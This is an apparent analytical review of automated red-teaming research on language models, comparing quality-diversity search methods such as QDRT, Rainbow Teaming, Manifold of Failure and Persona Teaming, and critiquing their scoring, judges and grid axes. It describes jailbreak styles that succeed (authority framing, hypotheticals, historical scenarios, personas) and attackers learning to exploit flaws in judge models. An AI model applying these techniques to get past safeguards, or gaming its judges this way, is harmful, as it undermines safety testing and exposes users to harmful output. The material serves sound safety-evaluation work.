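Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with other methods on three open models, with five runs each. The table gives the average QD-Score, out of 154, and coverage in brackets. GPT-4.1 labeled the styles.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
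| Fine-tuned attacker, no requested cell | 52.2 (60%) | 51.9 (69%) | 80.0 (73%) |
| Fine-tuned attacker, requested cell | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| REINFORCE (rewards harm only) | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets (one attacker) | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

QDRT beat GFlowNets, the strongest earlier trained attacker, by 26 percent in QD-Score and 28 percent in coverage, averaged over the three targets. Nearly all of the QD-Score gain comes from filling about 30 more cells, since the average elite is about as harmful under both methods. Average fitness, which is QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells, is about 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 on the three targets for QDRT, and 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for GFlowNets.

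Much of the coverage comes from simply asking the attacker for a specific cell. Before any reinforcement learning, an attacker that had learned to write prompts for a requested cell covered 75 to 83 percent of the grid, slightly more than the fully trained GFlowNets attacker on each target.

The ablations on three smaller models support the same conclusion. Several attackers with an ordinary reward did better than one, and organizing their replay buffer by cell helped further. Rewarding them for hitting the requested cell improved the results again, even when each attacker kept the styles it was first assigned at random. Reassigning the styles brought a further gain. The number of attackers seems to matter less, since on Gemma 2 9B the QD-Score was 91.3 with two attackers, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight.

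To test newer and larger targets, Wang and colleagues sent the prompts each method had written against Gemma 2 9B to five other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. QDRT's prompts transferred best. However, no attacker trained against GPT-5-Chat itself, which is no longer a current model. Prompts may also be weak even when coverage on such a target is high. The seed prompts, for example, covered 12 percent of the grid on Gemma 2 9B with an average fitness of about 0.12.

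### When a judge decides the cell

RainbowPlus, like Rainbow Teaming, never checks whether a prompt belongs in its assigned cell. Wang and colleagues evaluated every method with the same judges, whose labels placed Rainbow Teaming's prompts in only 40 to 66 percent of the grid's cells. Counted by their assigned cells, the same prompts would probably have filled nearly the whole grid. Some presumably didn't fit the cells they were written for, though the judges may have mislabeled others.

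Measuring the cell therefore replaces one source of error with another. If a mutator ignores an assignment, the archive has a prompt in the wrong cell, but the search isn't rewarded for the mistake. In QDRT, the judges that label the prompts also produce the coverage figure and set the reward. Because the reward depends on the judges, an attacker that finds a flaw in one will learn to exploit it.

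Wang and colleagues tested for this by having a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles after training. QD-Scores fell by 2 to 10 percent for QDRT and by 4 to 11 percent for the GFlowNets attacker, which had never trained on style labels. QDRT kept its lead on all three targets, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on quirks of GPT-4.1.

This is useful evidence about the ranking of methods but weaker evidence about individual cells. For example, if an archive has one slang prompt and one role-play prompt, each with a fitness of 0.9, and a second judge swaps their labels, each prompt moves to a different cell but coverage and QD-Score stay the same. The test also kept the original risk categories and harm scores, which both come from Llama Guard.

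For each style, Wang and colleagues print the attack with the highest harm score, and some of these examples look doubtful. The example for uncommon dialects is a garbled paragraph about rumors in a town, in no recognizable dialect. The target replied with friendly advice on improving the story, and Llama Guard gave the reply a harm score of 0.905. The example for historical scenarios mentions no historical period, and the reply opens with a father scraping burnt toast, yet that reply scored 0.958. The printed replies break off after a few sentences, so harmful text may have followed, but nothing in the openings suggests it.

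Part of the trouble may be that GPT-2 writes poorly. *Stable-GFlowNet* reports that harm classifiers can score gibberish at 0.2 to 0.3, which is enough to teach an attacker to produce more of it. To prevent this, the method gives no reward to a prompt whose least likely words are too improbable according to an ordinary language model.

The style labels are also loosely defined. One of the two worked examples in the instructions for QDRT's style judges illustrates "historical scenario" with a question about something a man did a year ago. Rainbow Teaming's definition requires a historical context that makes the behavior seem normal, so a judge that follows QDRT's example will label many prompts historical that Rainbow Teaming's definition would probably exclude. Wang and colleagues leave testing the style judges against human labels to future work.

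QDRT records both the cell it requested and the cell the judge reported, which allows a useful check. An auditor could publish how often the two agree, have people label a sample of the disagreements, and keep one judge out of training. It also helps to measure variety without the grid, as *T-MAP* does by comparing the wording and meaning of its elites and the actions they cause. In an audit for favoritism, some axes need no judge, since a simple program can check whether a prompt names a particular company.

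### Attackers trained without a grid

The REINFORCE attacker started from the fine-tuned model with no requested cell. Training it for harm, with a reward that ignored the grid, made its attacks more harmful but narrowed the range of situations they tested. Its QD-Score rose on all three targets, while its coverage fell from 60 to 58 percent, from 69 to 58 percent and from 73 to 68 percent.

Tava's studies of November 2026 show this process in more detail. They aimed to reproduce a loss of diversity that *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reported when an attacker and a defender trained together. The attacker was Qwen2.5 14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini. Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier marked each attack as a success or a failure. The update then made attacks more likely if they had succeeded where others for the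 same request had failed.

The mix of strategies also changed as the attacks became more alike. In the first three updates, 53 percent of successful attacks asked for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and 14 percent presented the request as hypothetical. In the last three, format requests fell to 16 percent and hypotheticals rose to 63 percent. Attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to look more alike when compared by meaning. Among attacks of similar length, the remaining spread was 68 to 72 percent instead of 61 to 63, so length explains part of the decline but not most of it.

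In the follow-up, Tava compared the standard setup with one in which the defender never changed and one in which the attacker learned half as fast. After 24 updates, the spread was 55 percent of the original in the standard setup, 52 percent with the unchanging defender and 71 percent with the slower attacker. By the end of the standard run, 83 to 88 percent of attacks opened with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with this opening succeeded 62 percent of the time, and all others 52 percent. So the attacker had largely abandoned approaches that still worked about half the time, in exchange for a success rate ten points higher.

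A grid like QDRT's could prevent some of this by protecting weaker attacks in other styles, but Tava never trained an attacker with one. A style axis would also miss a kind of narrowing that occurred in one of the earlier runs. In that run, the mix of strategies became more even, but attacks that used the same strategy for the same request became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130. Coverage could have risen during such a run even as the attacks within each cell converged.

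General rewards for variety also have problems. According to *SEMA-Auto* (2026), the experiments in *Learning to Attack and Defend* included a penalty against this kind of collapse, but it was hard to tune without weakening the attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents, found that attackers could satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. *CoFiBreak* (2026) notes that the usual distance measures partly reflect which harmful request an attack serves, so they are a poor guide to whether its method is new.

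Both papers respond by rewarding variety of strategy, much as QDRT does with its style axis. CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful detailed strategies as the strongest competing method. An attacker can also become more varied without a list of strategies. Stable-GFlowNet's changes to GFlowNet training raised the number of unique attacks from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92 percent. Without a grid, though, a tester can't control which kinds of attack are among the 134.

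CoFiBreak acknowledges that its fixed list of strategies cannot take in new ones as they emerge during training. QDRT has the same limitation, since its judge must give every prompt one of 11 style labels. An attack that fits none of them will be put in the wrong cell, where a more harmful attack in a listed style can replace it.

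## Manifold of Failure: mapping responses on two continuous scales

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) organizes its archive by two scores from 0 to 1 instead of by named categories. Query indirection measures how obliquely a prompt asks for unsafe content, and authority framing measures how much it invokes authority or permission. A judge can score any prompt on these scales, even one that fits no named category. Each scale has 25 equal steps, which makes 625 cells.

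Scales put the cells in a meaningful order, which lists of categories cannot do. In Rainbow Teaming's grid, slang is next to technical terms only because the categories happen to be listed in that order. On a scale, a prompt rated 0.60 should resemble one rated 0.64 more than one rated 0.10. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a model's failures cluster in part of the grid, and Munshi and colleagues conclude that they do.

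### How a prompt gets its position and its fitness

GPT-5-Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, rates each prompt on both scales. In an invented example, "How do I open this lock without a key?" might get 0.05 for indirection and 0 for authority. "I train locksmiths. What would a good exam answer about this lock look like?" might get 0.62 and 0.75, which puts it in the 16th step of the indirection scale and the 19th step of the authority scale.

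The search uses basic MAP-Elites, starting from 100 seed prompts that span a range of harms, with GPT-5-Mini as the mutator. Each run has a budget of 15,000 queries.

Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, assess the response in ten categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, manipulation and privacy violations. The fitness, which Munshi and colleagues call Alignment Deviation, is the highest of the ten scores:

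f(x) = max(h₁(x), h₂(x), ..., h₁₀(x))

Each response's score is the highest of its ten harm scores, so a response that scores 0.9 for privacy violations and 0 for everything else gets 0.9, whereas an average would give it 0.09. But the grid mixes the harms. One cell may hold a privacy failure and the next a hacking failure, and the map doesn't show which is which. Taking the highest of ten scores, and then keeping the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, also tends to select the judges' overestimates.

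Munshi and colleagues argue that an ordinary toxicity classifier would be a worse fitness function because it misses harmful content in a neutral or technical tone. That seems right, but their figures add little support. Average fitness is 22 percent lower with the classifier on all three targets, which is surprisingly uniform for such different models. They also derive the effect by argument in the accompanying text, so the figures may be estimates rather than measurements.

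### Three models and a threshold

The study counts a cell as harmful if its elite has a fitness above 0.5.

| Target model | Filled cells | Coverage | Average fitness | Highest fitness | Harmful cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63% | 0.931 | 1.00 | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36% | 0.730 | 1.00 | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72% | 0.472 | 0.50 | 0 |

The search found serious failures in 94 percent of the cells it filled for Llama-3-8B and 64 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.5 with any attack method Munshi and colleagues tried. All three are well behind today's models, but newer models did not necessarily stay within that limit. In smaller runs of 3,000 queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85 harmful cells and a highest fitness of 0.98.

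GPT-5-Mini's zero depends heavily on the threshold. Its average fitness was 0.472 and its highest 0.50, so most of its cells must lie just below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, at least 388 of its 452 cells would count as harmful, more than Llama-3-8B's 370 at 0.5.

Whether that would be unfair to GPT-5-Mini depends on what a score of 0.5 means, which is unclear. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ceiling in a rerun with GPT-4.1 as the only judge. The ceiling also appeared when a different attack method, GCG, targeted GPT-OSS-20B. Because the limit recurs so exactly, it looks more like a product of the scoring than a property of one model. The judges might give 0.5 to partial compliance, or to harmless answers on an alarming topic. Munshi and colleagues call human validation of the judges an important next step, and reading a few dozen of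 these responses would probably show what the score means.

### Why a safer model can have a higher QD-Score

An archive's QD-Score equals the number of filled cells times their average fitness. Small differences below come from rounding.

| Target model | Filled cells × average fitness | QD-Score | Harmful cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 × 0.931 | 366.9 | 370 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 × 0.472 | 213.2 | 0 |
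| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 × 0.730 | 165.8 | 146 |

GPT-5-Mini has a higher QD-Score than GPT-OSS-20B, even though it has no harmful cells and GPT-OSS-20B has 146. The discussion in *Manifold of Failure* mistakenly describes GPT-5-Mini's score as the lowest of the three models. The mistake is easy to make because readers expect the safest model to have the lowest score.

The QD-Score rises whenever the search fills another cell, even if the response is mild. If the search had filled 100 more cells on GPT-OSS-20B, each with a fitness of 0.5, the model's QD-Score would have risen by 50 to 215.8. That is higher than GPT-5-Mini's score, though none of the added cells would count as harmful.

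This is not a flaw when researchers use the measure for its original purpose. *Quality Diversity* used the QD-Score to compare search algorithms on the same maze, where a better algorithm fills more cells. It also noted that the highest attainable score was lower in the harder mazes, so comparing scores between mazes means little. Each target model is likewise a separate problem. QDRT used the measure properly when it compared attack methods on a fixed target, but ranking the targets by their scores is a misuse.

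The usual normalization would not help either. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts the lowest fitness in the archive from each elite's fitness and divides by the range. This makes algorithms comparable, but if an auditor normalized each target separately, GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of 0.5 would become 1.

Munshi and colleagues rank models by QD-Score in the smaller runs. Claude Haiku 3.5 ranks best of five models, with a score of 66.4, compared with 81.7 for Sonnet 4.6. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives an average fitness of about 0.57 for both models, so Haiku 3.5 ranks better only because the search filled fewer cells. The number of filled cells also varied a lot between runs.

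The number of harmful cells is a better guide to danger, and it should be reported with the fitness of the worst ones. Adding up preference gaps would cause the same problem in an audit for favoritism. A model with a gap of 0.05 in each of 400 cells would have a total of 20, while one with a gap of 0.9 in each of ten cells would have a total of 9. The second model surely needs investigating first, despite its lower total.

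### What PAIR found in the empty cells

Munshi and colleagues ran several other attack methods with the same budget of 15,000 queries and placed their prompts on the same grid. The methods included PAIR, which refines one prompt at a time, and TAP, which builds a tree of rewritten prompts and prunes the weak branches. Each entry below gives the number of filled cells, then the number of harmful cells.

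| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394; 370 | 227; 146 | 452; 0 |
| PAIR | 384; 291 | 395; 73 | 366; 0 |
| TAP | 261; 255 | 160; 68 | 188; 0 |
| Random prompts | 33; 30 | 5; 3 | 31; 0 |

(The results for GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters to a prompt, contain an error. On Llama-3-8B, GCG supposedly covered 7.2 percent of the grid, or 45 cells, and had 173 harmful ones.)

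On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered 63 percent of the grid and MAP-Elites 36 percent, so PAIR filled at least 168 cells that MAP-Elites left empty. Munshi and colleagues suggest that the low coverage may reflect a more complex landscape in the model, but PAIR's result indicates that the search was at least partly responsible. MAP-Elites' coverage also leveled off early in the run, which might have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the search had found everything there was to find.

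MAP-Elites still found twice as many harmful cells as PAIR on GPT-OSS-20B, which matters more than coverage for most red-teaming purposes. PAIR has no archive, yet it nearly matched MAP-Elites' coverage on Llama-3-8B. This weakens Munshi and colleagues' claim that the archive accounts for most of the coverage, which they base on treating random prompts as their method without an archive. The archive's clearer advantage was in finding more harmful cells on the two models that had any.

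Repeated runs of the same search can also give different results. In the smaller experiment, average coverage over three runs was 24 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so a single run could easily have filled 10 percent of the grid or 40 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had about the same average coverage, but its standard deviation was below 1 point.

A cell may also be empty because the search discarded the prompts that landed in it. The search settings include a minimum fitness of 0.05 for empty cells, which presumably means that the search discards a prompt if the target refuses it completely. This would help explain why random prompts filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B and only 5 on GPT-OSS-20B, even though the two scales rate only the prompt, so the same prompt should land in the same cell whichever model answers it. If so, some cells are empty because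 the target completely refused every prompt that landed there, and others because the search never sent one. An auditor could separate the two by logging how many prompts landed in each cell, including the discarded ones.

### Do failures form connected regions?

Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form continuous regions, which they call basins, rather than isolated points. If so, a developer could treat a whole region at once, and testing a few cells would reveal something about neighboring cells.

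The best evidence in "Manifold of Failure" comes from tests of defenses on Llama-3-8B. When a model paraphrased each prompt before the target saw it, 70 percent of the harmful cells stayed harmful, so most of these failures evidently did not depend on the exact wording of one prompt. With a filter that screens out improbable text, 77 percent stayed harmful, and with a defense based on written principles, 27 percent did.

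The maps are weaker evidence. Each cell shows only the best prompt the search found for it, so a solid red area means that at least one prompt worked in each cell, and other prompts with the same ratings may fail. Harmful cells would also often touch by chance. If 370 harmful cells were placed at random among the 625, about 97 percent of those away from the edges would share a side with another harmful cell. With 146 cells, as for GPT-OSS-20B, the figure would still be about 65 percent. A fairer test would shuffle the fitness values among the filled cells many times and check whether the real map is more clustered than the shuffled ones.

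Even if the result were positive, the search itself might have created the clusters. A rewritten prompt often resembles its parent, so neighboring cells may hold versions of one successful attack. In Rainbow Teaming, near-copies made the model's weaknesses look more numerous than they were, and here they could make weaknesses look more continuous than they are.

The rerun by Bhatt and colleagues, who include the whole original team, gives some evidence against smoothness. They ran the search on GPT-3.5-turbo with 400 evaluations, which filled 82 cells, 66 of them harmful. The steepest slope between any two filled cells was 23.63 per unit of distance. Neighboring cells are 0.04 apart, so fitness jumped by

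23.63 × 0.04 ≈ 0.95

from one cell to the next, which is nearly the whole range. With about five evaluations per filled cell, the lower of the two may simply have needed more attempts. Either way, an auditor could not have predicted one of those cells from the other.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that if prompts form one connected space and harm varies continuously across it, a filter that rewrites prompts smoothly and leaves safe ones alone cannot make every output safe. The proof does not show that real prompts meet these conditions. To link it to data, they rely on a theorem that a continuous surface can pass through any finite set of measurements. Such a surface exists however jagged the measurements are, so an archive can neither support nor contradict the premise that harm varies continuously.

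The shape of the regions also depends on which scales are used. Two prompts with the same indirection and authority appear as one point on the grid, even though they may differ in other ways, such as topic, language and length. If a model fails only on medical questions, its failures might appear as scattered dots here but as a solid block on a grid with topic as an axis. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that using two dimensions loses information. The cell size is also a choice. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed measures of quality and diversity that avoid dividing the descriptor space into cells. Such a measure would remove the arbitrary borders but would still rely on the ratings.

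Those ratings may be less precise than a grid of 25 steps requires. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on 13 numerical ranges, then converted the grades to a 100-point scale. When they compared grades given on a 0 to 1 range with those given on a 0 to 5 range, 5 to 28 percent differed by more than 10 points, depending on the benchmark. Ten points is two and a half cells on the Manifold of Failure grid. Across all the ranges, tasks that called for judgment were more affected than tasks with checkable answers, and rating how indirect a request is seems closer to a judgment task. However, Kim and colleagues studied grades for answers, and ratings of prompts could be steadier.

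This matters for one of the study's more striking findings, that the maps contain horizontal bands, which are narrow ranges of authority framing where fitness changes abruptly. Munshi and colleagues infer from these bands that models have distinct thresholds for recognizing authority. But in the smaller experiment, among the cells where all five models failed, the 12 with the highest average fitness occupy only 5 of the 25 steps on each scale, whereas 12 cells chosen at random would typically occupy nine or ten.

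Five models from three companies might share the same thresholds. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5-Mini tends to return the same few numbers, so some rows and columns receive many more prompts than others and end up with stronger elites. Rating the stored prompts again with a different model, or on a scale of 0 to 5, would help distinguish the two explanations. Bands caused by the rater's scoring should move, while thresholds in the target models should stay roughly where they are.

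## How the choice of axes decides which prompts are found and kept

The choice of axes matters more than whatever caused the bands that Munshi and colleagues saw in their maps, because the axes determine which prompts the search tries and which it keeps.

| Grid | Axes | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, unsafe responses | risk category, attack style | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Rainbow Teaming, trivia | topic, question word, length | 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 |
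| QDRT | risk category, attack style | 14 × 11 = 154 |
| *Manifold of Failure* | query indirection, authority framing | 25 × 25 = 625 |

None of these grids has an axis for the person, party, company or state that a prompt names.

### Direction, survival and cost

The axes direct the search. Rainbow Teaming's mutator rewrites each prompt to match a listed value. It regularly attempts slang, which is a listed attack style, but produces sarcasm only by accident because sarcasm isn't listed.

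In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that such targets mattered when they filled a grid of five poetic genres and five tones. They first had GPT-4 rewrite stored poems in "a different" genre and tone without saying which. Some cells stayed empty, partly because GPT-4 did not treat the limerick as an option. They then named a random genre and tone for each rewrite. That version scored about as well as requesting a new poem for a random cell each time, with no stored poem to build on. Similarly, much of QDRT's coverage came from asking the attacker for a specific cell.

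The axes also determine which prompts are kept. Prompts in the same cell compete, so the search can lose any variation that no axis measures. In another experiment, Bradley and colleagues generated stories about a spy and a politician, with one axis for which of the two was the hero. Many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters, which a writer would care about but no axis measured.

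Each added axis also leaves fewer iterations per cell. A grid with K axes of m values each has m^K cells, so N iterations give an average of N / m^K per cell. The table uses Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 iterations and ten values per axis. The last column assumes that the search draws cells uniformly at random.

| Axes | Cells | Iterations per cell | Cells the search never tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | almost none |
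| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

Rainbow Teaming tries candidates in batches, so with a third axis each cell would still get 32 candidates, down from 320. Restoring the original 20 iterations per cell would take 20,000 iterations, or about 20 days instead of two at the speed of the original runs.

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) points to a variant called CVT-MAP-Elites, which keeps the number of cells fixed however many axes there are. It spreads a fixed number of points through the space of descriptors and assigns each solution to the nearest one. As axes are added, each cell has to cover a wider range of each axis. With 1,000 cells and six axes, there are only about three divisions per axis, because 3.16^6 ≈ 1,000. The variant also needs a distance between any two values, which exists for length but not for a list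 of companies.

### Six prompts sorted two ways

In this invented example, a consumer-advice chatbot should never excuse misconduct by a business. A prompt's fitness is the share of ten responses that excuse it. The search has produced six prompts about two bakeries, Alder and Birch. Some are plain questions, and others set the question in a story.

| Prompt | Topic | Style | Entity | Fitness | Grid of topic and style | Grid of topic and entity |
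|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hygiene | plain | Alder | 0.9 | kept | kept |
| 2 | hygiene | plain | Birch | 0.4 | loses to 1 | kept |
| 3 | hygiene | story | Alder | 0.8 | kept | loses to 1 |
| 4 | refunds | plain | Alder | 0.7 | kept | kept |
| 5 | refunds | plain | Birch | 0.3 | loses to 4 | kept |
| 6 | refunds | story | Alder | 0.6 | kept | loses to 4 |

The grid of topic and style ends up with four prompts about Alder. Its owner learns that the chatbot excuses misconduct in both topics and both styles. But the archive contains no prompts about Birch, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot treats Birch more strictly or the search never tried any.

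With entity as an axis, the difference is clear (0.9 against 0.4 for hygiene and 0.7 against 0.3 for refunds). But this archive has no stories, so a developer would not learn that stories work too.

Both grids have 100 percent coverage. The QD-Score is 3.0 for topic and style and 2.3 for topic and entity, so the usual measures rank the grid that hides the difference between the bakeries higher. Keeping more than one prompt per cell does not necessarily help, because both Birch prompts score below RainbowPlus's threshold of 0.6.

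A grid with all three axes would keep all six prompts, in six of its eight cells. With ten values per axis, the grid would have 1,000 cells.

An entity axis alone does not measure favoritism either. The 0.5 difference between prompts 1 and 2 is a preference gap only if the two prompts are matched probes. In a real archive, the elites for two companies usually have different ancestors and wording, so some of the difference in fitness may come from the wording.

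### A category for voting procedures but none for favoritism

Wang and colleagues print the definitions of QDRT's 14 risk categories. Three of them come close to political favoritism:

- Elections covers factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, such as the time or place of voting.
- Defamation covers statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.
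- Hate covers responses that demean people for characteristics such as religion or national origin.

Suppose a prompt gets a model to recommend the same candidate for senator whatever the voter's priorities are. If the answer gives the right polling date, makes no false statement about the opponent and demeans nobody, it fits none of the three closest categories, which are elections, defamation and hate. The other 11, which include violent crimes, privacy and intellectual property, are even less relevant. A model could also favor one state's position in every territorial dispute without its answers fitting any of the 14 categories.

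Such an answer should also earn a low reward in QDRT, so training would steer the attackers away from prompts that reveal favoritism, even if they found one by chance.

Wang and colleagues say that their framework works with any definition of the axes, so an auditor could add a fifteenth category. A new category would not be enough to find partisan recommendations, because Llama Guard assigns the fitness scores. If it rates such a recommendation as safe, the new cells will keep whichever other prompts score as most harmful.

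### Varying who is asking

Both of QDRT's axes describe the request, whereas *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varies the person making it. It adds a step to RainbowPlus in which the mutator rewrites a prompt as a persona might. Some personas were experts in red-teaming, such as a political strategist or a historical revisionist, and others were ordinary users, such as a stay-at-home mother or a yoga instructor.

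Deng and colleagues wrote these four personas by hand. They also tested a version that generates personas during the search. A language model invents a persona for the current prompt, then scores how well the new persona and the current one fit that prompt. The new persona replaces the current one if it scores at least as high.

Each condition ran for 200 iterations of ten candidates. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. Diversity is again one minus Self-BLEU.

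| Condition | Attack success rate | Iterations with a success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| + political strategist | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| + historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| + stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| + yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| + generated experts | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| + generated users | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
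| Generated experts only | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Generated users only | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The historical revisionist persona more than doubled the success rate but made the prompts more alike. This trade-off seems to be usual, since a single persona brings the same vocabulary into every prompt. Generated experts, however, had twice the baseline's success rate with about the same diversity. Generated users produced the most varied prompts but only a small gain in success. The last two rows use personas without RainbowPlus's own rewriting by risk category and attack style. Both did worse than the corresponding combinations, so personas seem to supplement the existing axes more than replace them.

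Deng and colleagues attribute the revisionist's success to moving requests into earlier eras, such as the 1920s. But RainbowPlus already has an attack style for historical scenarios, so the persona may mostly have made the search use its best style more often. The gains for the two handwritten users, from 0.11 to 0.13, are small enough to be noise.

Persona guided the search in this experiment but was not an axis of the archive, so nothing guaranteed that prompts from every persona would survive. RainbowPlus stores many prompts per cell, which probably helped more of them survive. In a grid with one elite per cell, the revisionist's prompts would have replaced most of the others.

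Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical and do not reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would try. For example, successful prompts written as the stay-at-home mother often contained phrases such as "mom discreetly". An auditor who finds that a model treats two personas differently would have to check whether it is reacting to the person's background or to the stereotyped way the prompt presents it.

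### Groups that form during the search

A fixed list of categories cannot contain an attack that nobody has thought of. ToxSearch-S, which Shelar and Desell (2026) introduced in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, has no such list and instead groups similar prompts as the search goes on. The groups are called species, after the way natural evolution preserves variety.

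The distance between two prompts combines their meaning with the responses they draw:

d = 0.7 × (difference in meaning) + 0.3 × (difference in response)

The system compares prompts' meanings by converting each prompt into a list of 384 numbers (an embedding). It compares responses using eight scores from Perspective, Google's tool for rating the toxicity of text. Both differences run from 0 to 1. If two prompts differ by 0.30 in meaning and 0.10 in response, their distance is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.24. The fittest prompt in each group is its leader.

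1. Join: compare each new prompt with all the leaders. If the nearest is less than 0.25 away, the prompt joins that group, and it becomes the leader if it is fitter.
2. Wait: if no leader is that close, put the prompt in a reserve pool.
3. Form: look for similar prompts in the pool. Five or more around one leader become a new group.
4. Merge: combine two groups if their leaders come within 0.25 of each other.
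5. Trim: keep the 25 fittest members of each group, and return any that are now too far from the leader to the pool.
6. Freeze: if a group has supplied parents for seven generations without improving, stop using it. Remove groups with fewer than five members.

A group can break up when a fitter prompt becomes its leader, although no step splits groups directly. Members that now fall outside the radius around the new leader return to the pool and may start a group of their own.

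Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch-S five times against Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with ToxSearch, the same method without groups. Each ToxSearch-S run ended with 12 to 28 groups. Peak toxicity was about 0.73 with groups and 0.47 without, and the median of the ten most toxic responses was 0.66 with groups and 0.45 without. The 95th percentile of toxicity was about 0.30 for both methods, so the advantage was limited to a few extreme prompts.

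That advantage did not recur in a larger comparison published in June. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared seven runs each of ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus, all with the same starting prompts and 1,000 evaluations per run. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak and RainbowPlus the highest, though the differences were not statistically significant.

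The same study compared variety among the 50 most toxic prompts in each run. RainbowPlus's prompts were more spread out in meaning, while those of ToxSearch-S formed more clusters. Shelar and Desell interpret the clusters as many distinct kinds of failure. But a prompt counts toward a cluster only if it has close neighbors, so 50 completely different prompts would form no clusters. A high count may partly mean that ToxSearch-S wrote several versions of each successful prompt. Spread seems the better measure of variety here, and RainbowPlus's preset grid did better on it. Shelar and Desell note that ToxSearch-S changes prompts gradually, so 1,000 evaluations may be too few for its groups to develop fully.

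### How settings change the groups

The number of groups also depends on settings unrelated to the target model's weaknesses. In the June study, Shelar and Desell grouped the same 100 starting prompts using different weights in the distance formula.

| Weight on meaning | Weight on response | Pairs closer than 0.25 | Groups | Prompts left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0 | 100 |
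| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 2 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.9% | 4 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.9% | 7 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 27.2% | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.7% | 5 | 7 |

This happened mostly because nearly all the responses were mild, so a typical pair of these prompts differed by 0.434 in meaning but only 0.022 in response. With weights of 0.7 on meaning and 0.3 on response, the typical distance is about 0.31, above the threshold of 0.25. With equal weights, it falls to about 0.23, below the threshold. Putting more weight on responses made every pair look closer, much as a looser threshold would have.

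Even the hardware affected the number of groups. Runs that split the work over four parallel processes ended with significantly more groups than runs on a single process, although the strongest prompts were about equally toxic. The number of groups is therefore a poor estimate of how many kinds of failure a model has.

In November, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested grouping methods in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. They combined two measures of similarity with two rules for forming groups.

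- Embedding similarity compares the meaning of two prompts, as before.
- Entailment similarity uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another. Two prompts are close if each seems to imply the other.
- The leader rule puts a prompt in a group if it is close to the leader.
- The chain rule, a version of the clustering method DBSCAN, links prompts through their neighbors. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can share a group, even if A and C have little in common.

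They first sorted a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts and counted how many landed in a group about a different topic. Then they ran new searches, ten per combination, with 2,000 evaluations each. Fitness in these searches was a moderation model's score for illicit content. The last two columns give medians over these searches.

| Similarity | Rule | Off-topic members | Groups at the end | Average fitness of top 50 |
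|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | leader | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | chain | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment | leader | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment | chain | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |
| No groups | | | | 0.60 |

With entailment and the chain rule, a few weak links joined unrelated topics, and one group contained 96 percent of the grouped prompts. Searches that used this combination typically ended with two groups, yet they tied for the highest fitness. The differences in fitness between the two rules are uncertain because the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero under each measure of similarity.

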